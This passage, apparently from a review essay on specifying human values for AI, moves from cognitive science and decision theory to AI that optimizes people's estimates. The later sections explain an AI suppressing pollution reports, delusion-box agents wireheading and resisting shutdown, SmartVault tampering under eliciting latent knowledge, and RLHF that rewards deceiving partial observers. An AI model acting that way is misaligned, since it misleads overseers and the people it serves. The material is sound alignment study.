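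The model in the second row, which leaves out false beliefs, cannot predict what people think the student believed, and it predicts what they think he wanted less accurately than the full model does. The movement rules matched the full model on beliefs, but they had to be fitted to each experiment separately. They also did much worse in a second experiment, where participants had to work out the locations of three food carts from someone's path. The correlation was 0.61 for the movement rules and 0.91 for the full model.

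These numbers are impressive, but as *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds, not mental states* points out, the model has succeeded in constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires. The 0.91 for desires also comes mostly from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as whether the student turned back. Within each type, the model predicted almost none of the variation in people's desire ratings. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, observe that people often act from habit, so an observer who interprets every action as part of a rational plan will misread them. An AI that infers values from behaviour faces the same difficulty.

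Infants may already reason in a similar way. In an experiment that Spelke describes, ten-month-olds watched a character make more effort to reach one target than another. When both targets became equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character chose the one it had made less effort for. Apparently they had inferred how much the character valued each target and expected it to choose the one it valued more.

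### Living kinds

People also posit a hidden inner nature in each kind of animal and plant, which makes it what it is and causes its visible traits. Psychologists call this belief essentialism. In the 1980s Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it had become a skunk, while older ones insisted it was still a raccoon. Both groups accepted that someone could turn a coffeepot into a bird feeder. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman reported in 1991 that even four-year-olds expect a calf raised among pigs to grow up to moo.

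An essence is a hidden variable like "tree", which explains why things with bark also have roots. Children can use the idea of an essence without knowing what the essence consists of. Nothing in biology fits the idea very well, since members of a species vary and species change over time, but people who believe in essences still make many correct predictions about calves.

### How much is learned, and how much varies

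The strongest evidence that some of these variables are innate comes from newborn infants and newly hatched chicks, which can represent partly hidden objects with almost no visual experience. But the innate part may be small. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that appeared alternately from behind the same screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They could tell that the duck and the shoe looked different, but seemingly did not infer that there must be two objects.

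Children take longer to understand weight. By age three, according to *Preschool physics*, they expect a heavy object but not a light one to make a foam-rubber bridge collapse. Psychologists still do not know at what age children can consistently use weight to make things happen.

There is less complete evidence on how much the variables differ between cultures. Spelke and Kinzler cite two Amazonian peoples. The Pirahã, whose language reportedly has no number words beyond "two", can track as many objects at once as other people can. The Munduruku, who have no counting routine, compare large sets as accurately as educated French adults do. This is good evidence that these abilities do not come from schooling or number words, but two societies are a small sample for inferring that the abilities are universal.

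Experience matters more for social categories. Three-month-old Israeli infants from white families prefer to look at white faces, and Ethiopian infants in Ethiopia prefer black ones, but Israeli infants from African families show no consistent preference. Spelke and Kinzler (2009) acknowledge in *Innateness, Learning, and Rationality* that understanding of the social world takes on "myriad forms across cultures". People's models are therefore likely to have physical objects in common, but one person's model may contain ancestral spirits or castes that another's lacks.

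### Do AI models posit the same things?

An AI trained on human language and images will not necessarily learn these variables. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) reported gaps in the core knowledge of models that process images as well as text. AI has improved quickly since then, so the gaps may have closed. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, an AI could pass a test designed for infants without using the variables that infants use.

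This is a harder version of the dispute over the rotating screen. Bogartz and his co-authors could explain a result by familiarity after showing infants a few events. A large AI model may have been trained on millions of descriptions of hidden objects, including descriptions of the experiments themselves. Even perfect agreement in predictions would not settle the matter, as the loaded die example showed. Researchers would have to look inside the AI's model and define what counts as the same variable.

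### Using the list

Persisting objects, living kinds, and agents who have beliefs and goals are a reasonable starting point for specifying a valuer's variables. For some of these, the computer models also describe how evidence bears on the variable, which is useful because people often cannot say what evidence they rely on. For example, adults who lose their bearings in a bare rectangular room report that they are guessing where an object is hidden, yet they search only in corners that fit the shape of the room.

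The list helps much less with fairness, dignity or friendship. Spelke knows of no detailed model of core social knowledge, let alone one tested in the way that models of block towers and food trucks have been. She also thinks young infants interpret a movement either as an action on an object or as a social gesture, but not both. Friends do things together and for each other, so a concept of friendship presumably has to combine the two interpretations, and children must build it later. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* also finds that predicting subtle social emotions requires more elaborate hidden variables than explaining actions usually does.

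People do not value everything they use to make predictions. Someone crossing a wet floor takes its friction into account but does not care about friction for its own sake. Sorting people into "us" and "them" is a more troubling case. Spelke and Kinzler suspect that this habit once helped people find trustworthy partners and now contributes to discord and war. Many people who do this would be appalled if an AI treated group membership as an input to their utility function merely because it appears in their world model.

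## Utility over an agent's own propositions

People's world models include variables they rely on, such as friction, and variables they care about, such as their friends. Their utility functions therefore take only some of the variables in their world models as inputs. Decision theorists have given two main accounts of what these inputs are. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage attached utility to complete outcomes, described in every respect that matters to the person. In 1965, Richard Jeffrey attached it to any proposition the person can entertain. Jeffrey's account better fits people who care about friends, forests and perhaps ghosts, though it leaves much unexplained.

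### States, consequences and acts

Savage's theory has three kinds of object. A state describes whatever is relevant to the decision and outside the person's control. A consequence can involve, in his words, "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, retell Savage's example of a man who is finishing an omelette. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is on the table. The utilities below are made up.

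| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

If he is 90% sure that the egg is good, the expected utilities are 9, 8.8 and 7.1, and he should break it straight into the bowl. At 80% they are 8, 8.6 and 7.2, and he should use the saucer.

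Savage derived these numbers from the man's preferences among acts, without assuming that the man has them in his head. He proved that if the preferences satisfy certain postulates, they fix a single probability distribution over the states and, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, a single utility function over the consequences. The man then always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. A result like this is called a representation theorem.

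The probabilities come from bets. If the man would rather bet on the egg being good than on rain tomorrow, with the same prize for either, he thinks a good egg is more likely than rain. To turn these comparisons into numbers, Savage assumed that people can divide the possibilities as finely as they need to, for example by including the results of a long series of coin tosses.

A consequence can include hidden variables, such as a friend's happiness, but it must also include many other details. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. Savage's theory requires that the value of a consequence not depend on the state, but money may be worth more to people who are ill, because they have to pay for things they used to do themselves. The theory also requires that the states not depend on the act, but people with insurance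 may take less care of their health. Adding detail about family support, public services, state of mind and so on can restore both conditions, though few people could supply all of that detail.

The theorem also relies on acts that nobody could perform. It requires, for every consequence, an act that produces that consequence in every state, including an act that makes a six-egg omelette even when one of the six eggs is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two such constant acts are enough if each act has only finitely many possible consequences, but the theory still needs detailed consequences.

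### Small worlds

*Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes passages in which Savage describes an ideal where a person makes just one decision, how to live, once and for all. Savage grants that this is "highly unrealistic". In practice, people isolate a manageable problem and describe it coarsely, ignoring many distinctions between states. Savage called such a description a small world.

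Savage explained the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs, which *Making decisions in large worlds* repeats. In a small world people can always look before they leap, while in a large world they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

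But a small world can give the wrong answer about what someone believes. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be ill or well next year. Each extra £100 is worth 2 units of utility to her if she is ill and 1 if she is well. If we describe her choices coarsely, with sums of money as the consequences, she prefers £100 in the event of illness to £100 in the event of health. By Savage's method, this means that she thinks illness more likely. Her choices are in fact exactly those of someone who values money equally in both cases and gives illness a probability of

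(0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3

A finer description that included what the money would do for her would return the probability to 1/2 and change the utilities to match. So the coarse and fine descriptions give her different beliefs and values, although her choices are the same.

Savage knew that small and large worlds could give different results in this way, and he tried to define when a small world is satisfactory. He was dissatisfied with his answer because there seemed to be no way to check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, says the two main problems with Savage's theorem are constant acts and the inability to handle small-world decisions. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) notes that Savage's axioms do not by themselves make it optimal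 to maximize expected utility in a small world.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes that small worlds are frameworks people construct to make judgements. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. This view is sensible for simple decisions, such as Savage's example of making an omelette, but it poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes to write down a person's values. Like a small world, "my friend is happy" is a coarse description, and there is no obvious level of detail at which to stop refining it.

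### Desirability for every proposition

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem, does not need such a level because it replaces states, consequences and acts with a single kind of object, the proposition. Bradley points out that rain is a state of the world for a farmer and a consequence for a shaman who knows a rain dance. In Jeffrey's theory it is the same proposition for both.

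The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if X and Y are in the collection, so are "X and Y", "X or Y" and "not X". Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability U, a number for how good it would be if the proposition were true. For incompatible X and Y, the two are related by

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The right-hand side is a weighted average. The weight on U(X) is P(X) / [P(X) + P(Y)], the probability the agent would assign to X after learning only that X or Y was true.

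Suppose a valuer cares about their ancestors' spirits but is not certain that there are any.

| Proposition | P | U |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestors' spirits are content | 0.6 | 10 |
| The ancestors' spirits are discontent | 0.3 | −5 |
| There are no spirits | 0.1 | 2 |

Then

U(there are spirits) = [(0.6 × 10) + (0.3 × −5)] / (0.6 + 0.3) = 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.0

and the desirability of the whole, meaning the proposition that one of the three is true, is

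(0.9 × 5.0) + (0.1 × 2) = 4.7

The agent can divide a proposition into more specific ones at any time. "The spirits are content" might divide into "content because of last week's offering" (P 0.2, U 13) and "content for some other reason" (P 0.4, U 8.5). Weighted by probability, these average to 10, the utility of the original proposition, so nothing else has to change. In Bolker's version of the theory, the agent can always divide a proposition further, so there are no maximally specific worlds. Utility attaches directly to propositions about tables, people and spirits, and the agent never has to describe a complete universe to evaluate one.

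In this theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Suppose the valuer is as likely to make another offering as not. They assign probability 0.8 to the spirits being content if they make the offering and 0.4 if they don't, and probability 0.1 to there being no spirits either way. If the offering costs nothing, its desirability is (0.8 × 10) + (0.1 × −5) + (0.1 × 2) = 7.7. The desirability of making no offering is (0.4 × 10) + (0.5 × −5) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.7. The two average to 4.7, as they should.

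Jeffrey recommended choosing the act with the highest desirability. Causal decision theorists object that desirability measures how welcome a piece of news is, and good news is not always worth bringing about. In the earlier example, the friend's smile was good news, but ordering the friend to smile gained the valuer nothing. The dispute is mostly about the rule for choosing, not about what utility attaches to. Joyce extends Bolker's theorem to support either rule.

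The theory also treats "my friend is happy" and "I believe that my friend is happy" as different propositions, a distinction that mattered in the experience machine. An agent can assign high desirability to the first and hardly any to the second. However, the theory does not explain what in the world would make "my friend is happy" true, so it leaves the pointers problem open.

### Reductive utility

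Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, used Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he called reductive utility, which he thought many people in AI alignment held without stating it. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy.

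Someone who holds this view and cares about beauty needs a utility function that computes beauty from a list of particle positions, because that list is its only input. They also cannot be unsure how good a world is once they know every physical fact about it. Demski starts from the agent instead. Agents infer both tables and quarks from experience, so a proposition about a table can have its own desirability, whatever tables turn out to be made of. Physicalists can accept this, since "tables consist of particles" is another proposition. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

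His argument about computation uses the example of an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can output 10 once it finds a press. If it hasn't found one, it can never output −10, because the agent may still press the button later. So no program computes this utility function, and reductive utility rules it out.

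Yet an agent can easily keep track of its expectations. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will first press it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The desirability of its situation is therefore 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. Each of these takes a line of arithmetic. (An agent with these expectations would of course press the button at once.)

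Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of agents, showed in a review of Demski's essay that the example depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. In her version, somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process, but no program can compute the probability that the button ever goes down. Kosoy also doubts that theorists need uncomputable utility functions while they still understand the computable ones so poorly.

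Demski later conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining separate points. Someone could define utility on complete worlds without requiring it to be computable, or define it on propositions without considering computation. The argument that people can evaluate propositions about tables and friends without evaluating universes still holds, and Demski says that Jeffrey had largely made it decades earlier.

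### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, reach a similar position by asking what a theory must allow an agent to think about. They propose that the theory must cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about herself (richness), and nothing she considers impossible (austerity).

Herrmann and his co-authors argue that Savage's theory fails on richness because it treats acts and states as separate kinds of thing. The man making the omelette has a probability that the egg is rotten but none that he will use the saucer. They argue that it also fails on austerity because he must have preferences over every function from states to consequences. The omelette problem has two states and six different consequences, which makes 36 acts, but he could perform only three of them. Their own example is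 an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it does not. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will use the saucer" is a proposition like any other, so it can have a probability, and the man does not need preferences over such impossible acts.

The austerity argument seems better than the richness argument. A commenter on the essay replied that Savage's theory can be made rich by stretching the definitions of state, act and consequence, so the difference in richness may be one of convenience. Gaifman and Liu's result reduces the number of impossible acts, but their agent must still rank any act that follows one plan in some states and another plan in the rest.

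In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition with probability zero has no desirability, because the formula would divide zero by zero. If the valuer became certain that there were no spirits, they could no longer say, within the theory, that contented spirits would have been better than discontented ones. Joyce raises a similar problem about choice. Someone who is sure that she will do A may still want to say that B was the best of the options she rejected, but in Jeffrey's theory those options have no desirabilities to compare.

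### What preferences leave undetermined

Bolker's theorem is the counterpart of Savage's, and derives probabilities and desirabilities from preferences among propositions. Its most natural axiom is averaging. If someone would rather visit one museum than another, then "I visit one or the other" must rank between the two. The other main axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to infer beliefs from preferences. Suppose two incompatible propositions are equally desirable, and each is joined by "or" to the same third proposition, which is better or worse than they are. If the two combinations are also equally desirable, the third proposition has changed the desirability of both by the same amount, so the original two must be equally probable. Under impartiality, the result would be the same whichever third proposition one used.

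Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, doubt that this is a better foundation than Savage's. They think the difficulties about states, consequences and acts call for keeping the three concepts distinct, and that treating them all as propositions blurs them. They also see no reason to accept impartiality apart from its usefulness in the proof, a weakness that Bolker and Jeffrey both admitted. The theorem also applies only to a very special algebra that is infinitely divisible and in which even infinite collections of propositions have a disjunction.

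Joyce reasonably answers the last point by saying that the agent does not need preferences over such an enormous algebra, only preferences that could be extended to one without inconsistency. The objection also matters less to someone who only wants to use the averaging formula, which worked for three propositions about spirits.

A more troublesome fact is that even a complete set of preferences does not settle what the agent believes. Measure desirability from the value of the whole, so that the whole gets 0. Then one can replace P and U by

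P′(X) = P(X) × [cU(X) + 1] and U′(X) = aU(X) / [cU(X) + 1]

for any positive a and any c that keeps cU(X) + 1 positive for every proposition, and the ranking of propositions stays the same. In the spirits example, subtracting 4.7 gives desirabilities of 5.3, −9.7 and −2.7. Taking a = 1 and c = 0.05 produces a second set of numbers.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spirits are content | 0.60 | 5.3 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
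| The spirits are discontent | 0.30 | −9.7 | 0.15 | −18.8 |
| There are no spirits | 0.10 | −2.7 | 0.09 | −3.1 |

Someone who thinks the spirits are quite likely to be discontent, and minds moderately, can have the same preferences as someone who thinks this half as likely and minds nearly twice as much. Savage's theorem doesn't have this ambiguity once the description of the problem is fixed.

There are two known remedies. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, then c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique, but this is an odd requirement to place on anyone's values. Joyce instead adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable than others. Mongin and Baccelli consider that a serious drawback, because decision theorists have traditionally derived beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce thinks the tradition is mistaken, and for present purposes he seems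 to be right. A valuer with a world model already has beliefs, so the ambiguity is an obstacle only for an observer who knows nothing but the valuer's preferences.

Kosoy's main objection is that Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of how to define values over human welfare rather than quantum fields, though she agrees that doing so is more natural. A full account would have to specify the language in which agents build their propositions and how desirabilities change in response to observations. It would also need a proof of something useful about agents who follow it. Demski hoped to fill the gap with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. On his proposal, agents may revise their expectations however they like, as long as nobody can easily exploit them with a series of bets. Kosoy was not convinced that this would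 work. She also argues that abandoning the utility function may be unnecessary, because a formal model of her own keeps it and still handles changes of ontology.

### When a new proposition enters the algebra

The lack of a rule for revision matters most when people think of something new. Bradley holds that standard decision theory is essentially correct for agents who are aware of every relevant possibility and can form precise judgements about them all. Most people are not in that position. They may at least suspect as much, and Modica has a way to represent the suspicion. He distinguishes a consequence from an act that, as far as the person can tell, always leads to it. The act may have effects that the person has not thought of, so its value lies somewhat closer to a middling value m:

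value of act = m + α × (value of consequence − m)

where α is between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the person trusts their model. If m is 2 and α is 0.75, an act that seems certain to bring a consequence worth 10 is worth 8, and one that seems certain to bring −6 is worth −4. This makes people cautious, but it cannot tell them what they have overlooked.

Suppose that the valuer with the ancestors now hears of a new possibility: there are spirits, but they take no interest in the living and are neither content nor discontent. The valuer gives this a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 0. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a principle for such cases, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios when possibilities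 are added. The old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 all shrink by a fifth, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. Bradley has defended a similar principle that covers desirabilities as well, so the old values of 10, −5 and 2 stay where they are. The whole is now worth

(0.48 × 10) + (0.24 × −5) + (0.08 × 2) + (0.2 × 0) = 3.76

instead of 4.7. The valuer's prospects look worse, although they have observed nothing about the spirits and still judge each of the old possibilities as they did before. No principle supplied the 0.2 or the 0 for the new possibility. The valuer had to come up with both.

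The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. For example, the valuer might think the spirits could be discontent mainly because the harvest failed, and then learn that soil blight exists. Blight would explain the bad harvest just as well, so discontent should become less likely relative to contentment. If the ratio of contentment to discontent moves from 2:1 to 4:1 while "there are no spirits" stays at 0.1, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.18 and 0.1, and the value of the whole rises from 4.7 to 6.5. One could defend the principle by separating becoming aware of blight from reconsidering the evidence, but the change in the ratio comes entirely from the second step, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't cover.

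It can also be unclear which new proposition corresponds to an old one. Before hearing about indifferent spirits, the valuer gave "there are spirits" a desirability of 5.0 and treated it as equivalent to "the spirits are content or discontent". In the new algebra these are different propositions. "The spirits are content or discontent" still gets 5.0, but "there are spirits" now includes the indifferent ones and gets 3.6 / 0.92, or about 3.9. If the valuer had promised a friend to hope that there are spirits, it would be hard to say which proposition the promise was about. This is a small pointers problem between two of the same person's world models.

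## Optimizing a person's estimate instead of the thing estimated

An AI can help someone poorly even when that person knows exactly which proposition they care about. An AI that learns from people's reactions gets evidence mainly about their beliefs, so it may become very good at producing pleasant beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Let a be the AI's action, o what the valuer sees afterwards, and X the latent variables that the valuer cares about. The AI could maximize either of two quantities:

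estimate: the sum over all o of P(o | do(a)) × E_V[u(X) | o]

value: E[u(X) | do(a)]

E_V is an average under the valuer's world model, while P and E describe how the world really behaves. The first quantity is the valuer's expected utility after seeing o, averaged over what they might see. An AI can raise it by improving X or by changing o so that the valuer thinks better of X.

### Repair and suppression

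Suppose a factory leaks solvent into a town's river in one year out of five. The local newspaper reports 90% of the leaks and never reports one that did not happen. A resident knows all this, and assigns utility 1 to a year without a leak and 0 to a year with one. If the paper reports a leak, the resident's expected utility is 0. If it reports nothing, the resident's expected utility is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 0.976

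An AI can now either repair the pipes, which cuts the chance of a leak to 0.05, or suppress all reports of leaks. The resident won't find out about either action.

| Action | Chance of no report | Resident's average estimate | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Repair | 0.955 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Suppress | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

An AI that maximizes the estimate will suppress the reports, which does not improve the river. If it could not suppress them, it would repair the pipes, so a developer who tested it under those conditions would think it was working well. The estimate also undervalues the repair (0.93 instead of 0.95) because the resident does not know about it.

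Suspicion alone does not help the resident. Suppose they think it equally likely that someone has suppressed the reports and that nobody has interfered. Their estimate after silence is then 0.8 / 0.91, or about 0.88, so suppression scores 0.88 and repair 0.84. However suspicious the resident becomes, their estimate is still higher after silence than after a report, and suppression guarantees silence. The AI's ranking changes only if the resident knows which action it took. Their average estimates are then correct, at 0.95 for repair and 0.80 for suppression.

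The photographs of possible worlds in *The Pointers Problem* work the same way. If a few of them show mass graves in news broadcasts and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that people mainly want to keep mass graves out of the news. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because an estimate can only be wrong if there is a real value it can differ from. Whether a river contains solvent is a reasonably clear question, but if a person cares about the contentment of ghosts, it is unclear what numbers belong in the last column.

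### Asking about actions instead

The AI could instead describe the actions it could take and ask the person to rank them. A resident who understood the two options would choose the repair. The person would rank the actions by E_V[u(X) | do(a)], which is another estimate from the same world model. According to Wentworth, this works only if people have enough computing power to predict each action's effects, their world models are accurate enough to make those predictions correct, and the actions can be represented in those models.

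A capable AI's plan could easily break the first condition. It might consist of thousands of business transactions that, among other effects, close the newspaper, and no resident could trace them all. The third condition fails for actions the person has no concept of. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's world model at all.

The second condition is the hardest to check. We usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but here it has to be right about latent variables. One resident might think that leaks happen in 20% of years and that the paper reports 90% of them, while a neighbour thinks that leaks happen in 36% of years and that the paper reports half of them. Both expect a report in 18% of years, so back issues of the paper can't show which of them is right, however many they read. They may still disagree about how much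 to spend on pipes.

### The delusion box

An artificial agent can have the same fault without any person to mislead, if its utility function takes its own observations as inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses this case using variants of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the best expected future. No real computer could run AIXI. Each agent in the paper has a "delusion box" between the world and its sensors. Along with each action, the agent supplies a program that the box applies to whatever the world sends before the agent receives it.

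| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward signal contained in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Produces the required observations directly |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Gives itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Does not use it consistently |

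Let p be the probability the reinforcement learner assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without the box, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1 / (2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5. It can raise p that far by experimenting with the box. The knowledge-seeker behaves differently because it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it writes itself.

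Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, though the distinction hardly matters for the reinforcement learner because its case is so simple. They also let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified version of that setting, the best reinforcement learner acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program, since losing the program is the one thing that can still reduce its reward. A deluded agent could therefore resist being switched off.

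None of these agents has a false belief about its own utility. The reinforcement learner values a number in its observations and obtains that number. The mistake, if there is one, is that the designers used the number to stand for something in the world that they cared about. The delusion box therefore shows what happens when an observable replaces a latent variable in a utility function, which is slightly different from replacing the variable with someone's estimate of it.

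### Utility over a learned model

People can often avoid deluding themselves, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes copying how they do it. While Hibbard was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He based this belief on his mental model of the dogs rather than on current observations, and he wanted to avoid any delusion that would stop him from keeping that model accurate.

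A model-based utility function works in two steps. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of observations and actions. It then computes utility from the hidden states of that model:

u(h) = the sum over all z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q is the utility of that history.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and gets utility 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. The variables follow a fixed cycle with a 1% chance of disruption at each step, so the agent has to keep watching the first two to infer the third. It also has a "delusion box" that lets it overwrite its own observations, but using it would make the agent lose track of the cycle, and its expected utility would fall towards the 0.5 it could get by guessing.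 In his second example, the agent tries to predict a variable that it observes directly. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches and 0.5 if it overwrites what it sees. So neither agent uses its delusion box.

Hibbard's proposal depends on the history h including the agent's own actions. If the agent overwrites its observations, h records this, and the agent discounts them accordingly. The resident by the river is easy to fool because their estimate doesn't account for what the AI has done. The proposal therefore removes the gap between estimate and value when the same agent makes the estimate and acts.

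He acknowledges the proposal's limits. He argues from two examples and does not prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves. Both examples also reward the agent for matching or predicting a variable, which makes information unusually valuable. If the environment were fully predictable, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe it. The agent also needs a good model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves trying to dry their hair.

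A bigger difficulty is that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only write specifications, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and hope that these later match something in the model. Hibbard assumed that some algorithm would do the matching. If it finds nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching, and a match may change as the agent learns more. He thought that designers could make good enough assumptions about the physical world for this to work. That may be true of John Smith's health, but the algorithm he assumed would have to solve the pointers problem itself.

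Hibbard also proves that, under some assumptions, an agent will not rewrite its utility function, because it would judge the change by its current function. This gives less protection when the agent is still learning what its utility function should be. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes "direct" wireheading, in which an agent deludes itself to satisfy a given utility function, from shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's result covers only direct wireheading. An AI that learned the resident's values from letters to the newspaper might still influence the letters so that they indicated values that were easier to satisfy.

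### Asking the AI what it knows

When people judge an AI's plans, their estimates matter again, however good the AI's own model is. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The AI that operates the machinery has a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for actions that will get a good judgement, so it is maximizing an estimate. The actions it finds may leave the diamond on its pedestal, but they may also replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera.

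More cameras would make this harder, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fake their footage too. To predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors would rather use that information than rely on more cameras, so they consider adding a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered truthfully in harder ones.

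This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator works out the values of people's variables from the values of the predictor's. For example, the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents and answers with what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted footage.

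In every training case, the people who label the data know what happened. Their conclusions match the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes. The reporters differ only in cases where something fools the person, which are the cases a reporter is needed for.

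One could try to create cases that fool some people but not others. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to trick an observer, and then labels the results. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that is not among the three the observer thinks of. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the answer wrong, but one that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses, would get it right. That reporter would still miss tampering that no human could recognize.

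Another option is to change what the training rewards. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to favour reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator ignores most of it. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations that a person would think possible after seeing the footage, and answers as if that were the real one. Its answers are sensitive to the internal state but no more honest than the human simulator's.

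These worst-case arguments show that the data permit a human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. The arguments also make the simplifying assumption that people and the predictor both reason with tidy networks of variables, although a method that fails in the tidy case is hard to trust in a messy one. The scenario exactly fits the distinction between a thing and a person's estimate of it, since the diamond's location is a latent variable and the human simulator reports a person's estimate of that location. It fits so well partly because the questions are easy to understand and there is clearly a fact about whether the diamond is in the room.

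### Feedback from people who see only part of the state

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's outputs, an algorithm infers a scoring rule that would explain their choices, and further training pushes the model towards high scores. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what RLHF does when people see only part of what the model did.

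They write G(s) for the true value of s, a complete sequence of events. The person sees only the observations O(s) and forms beliefs about what happened, so they judge s by

G_obs(s) = the person's average of G over the sequences they think could have produced O(s)

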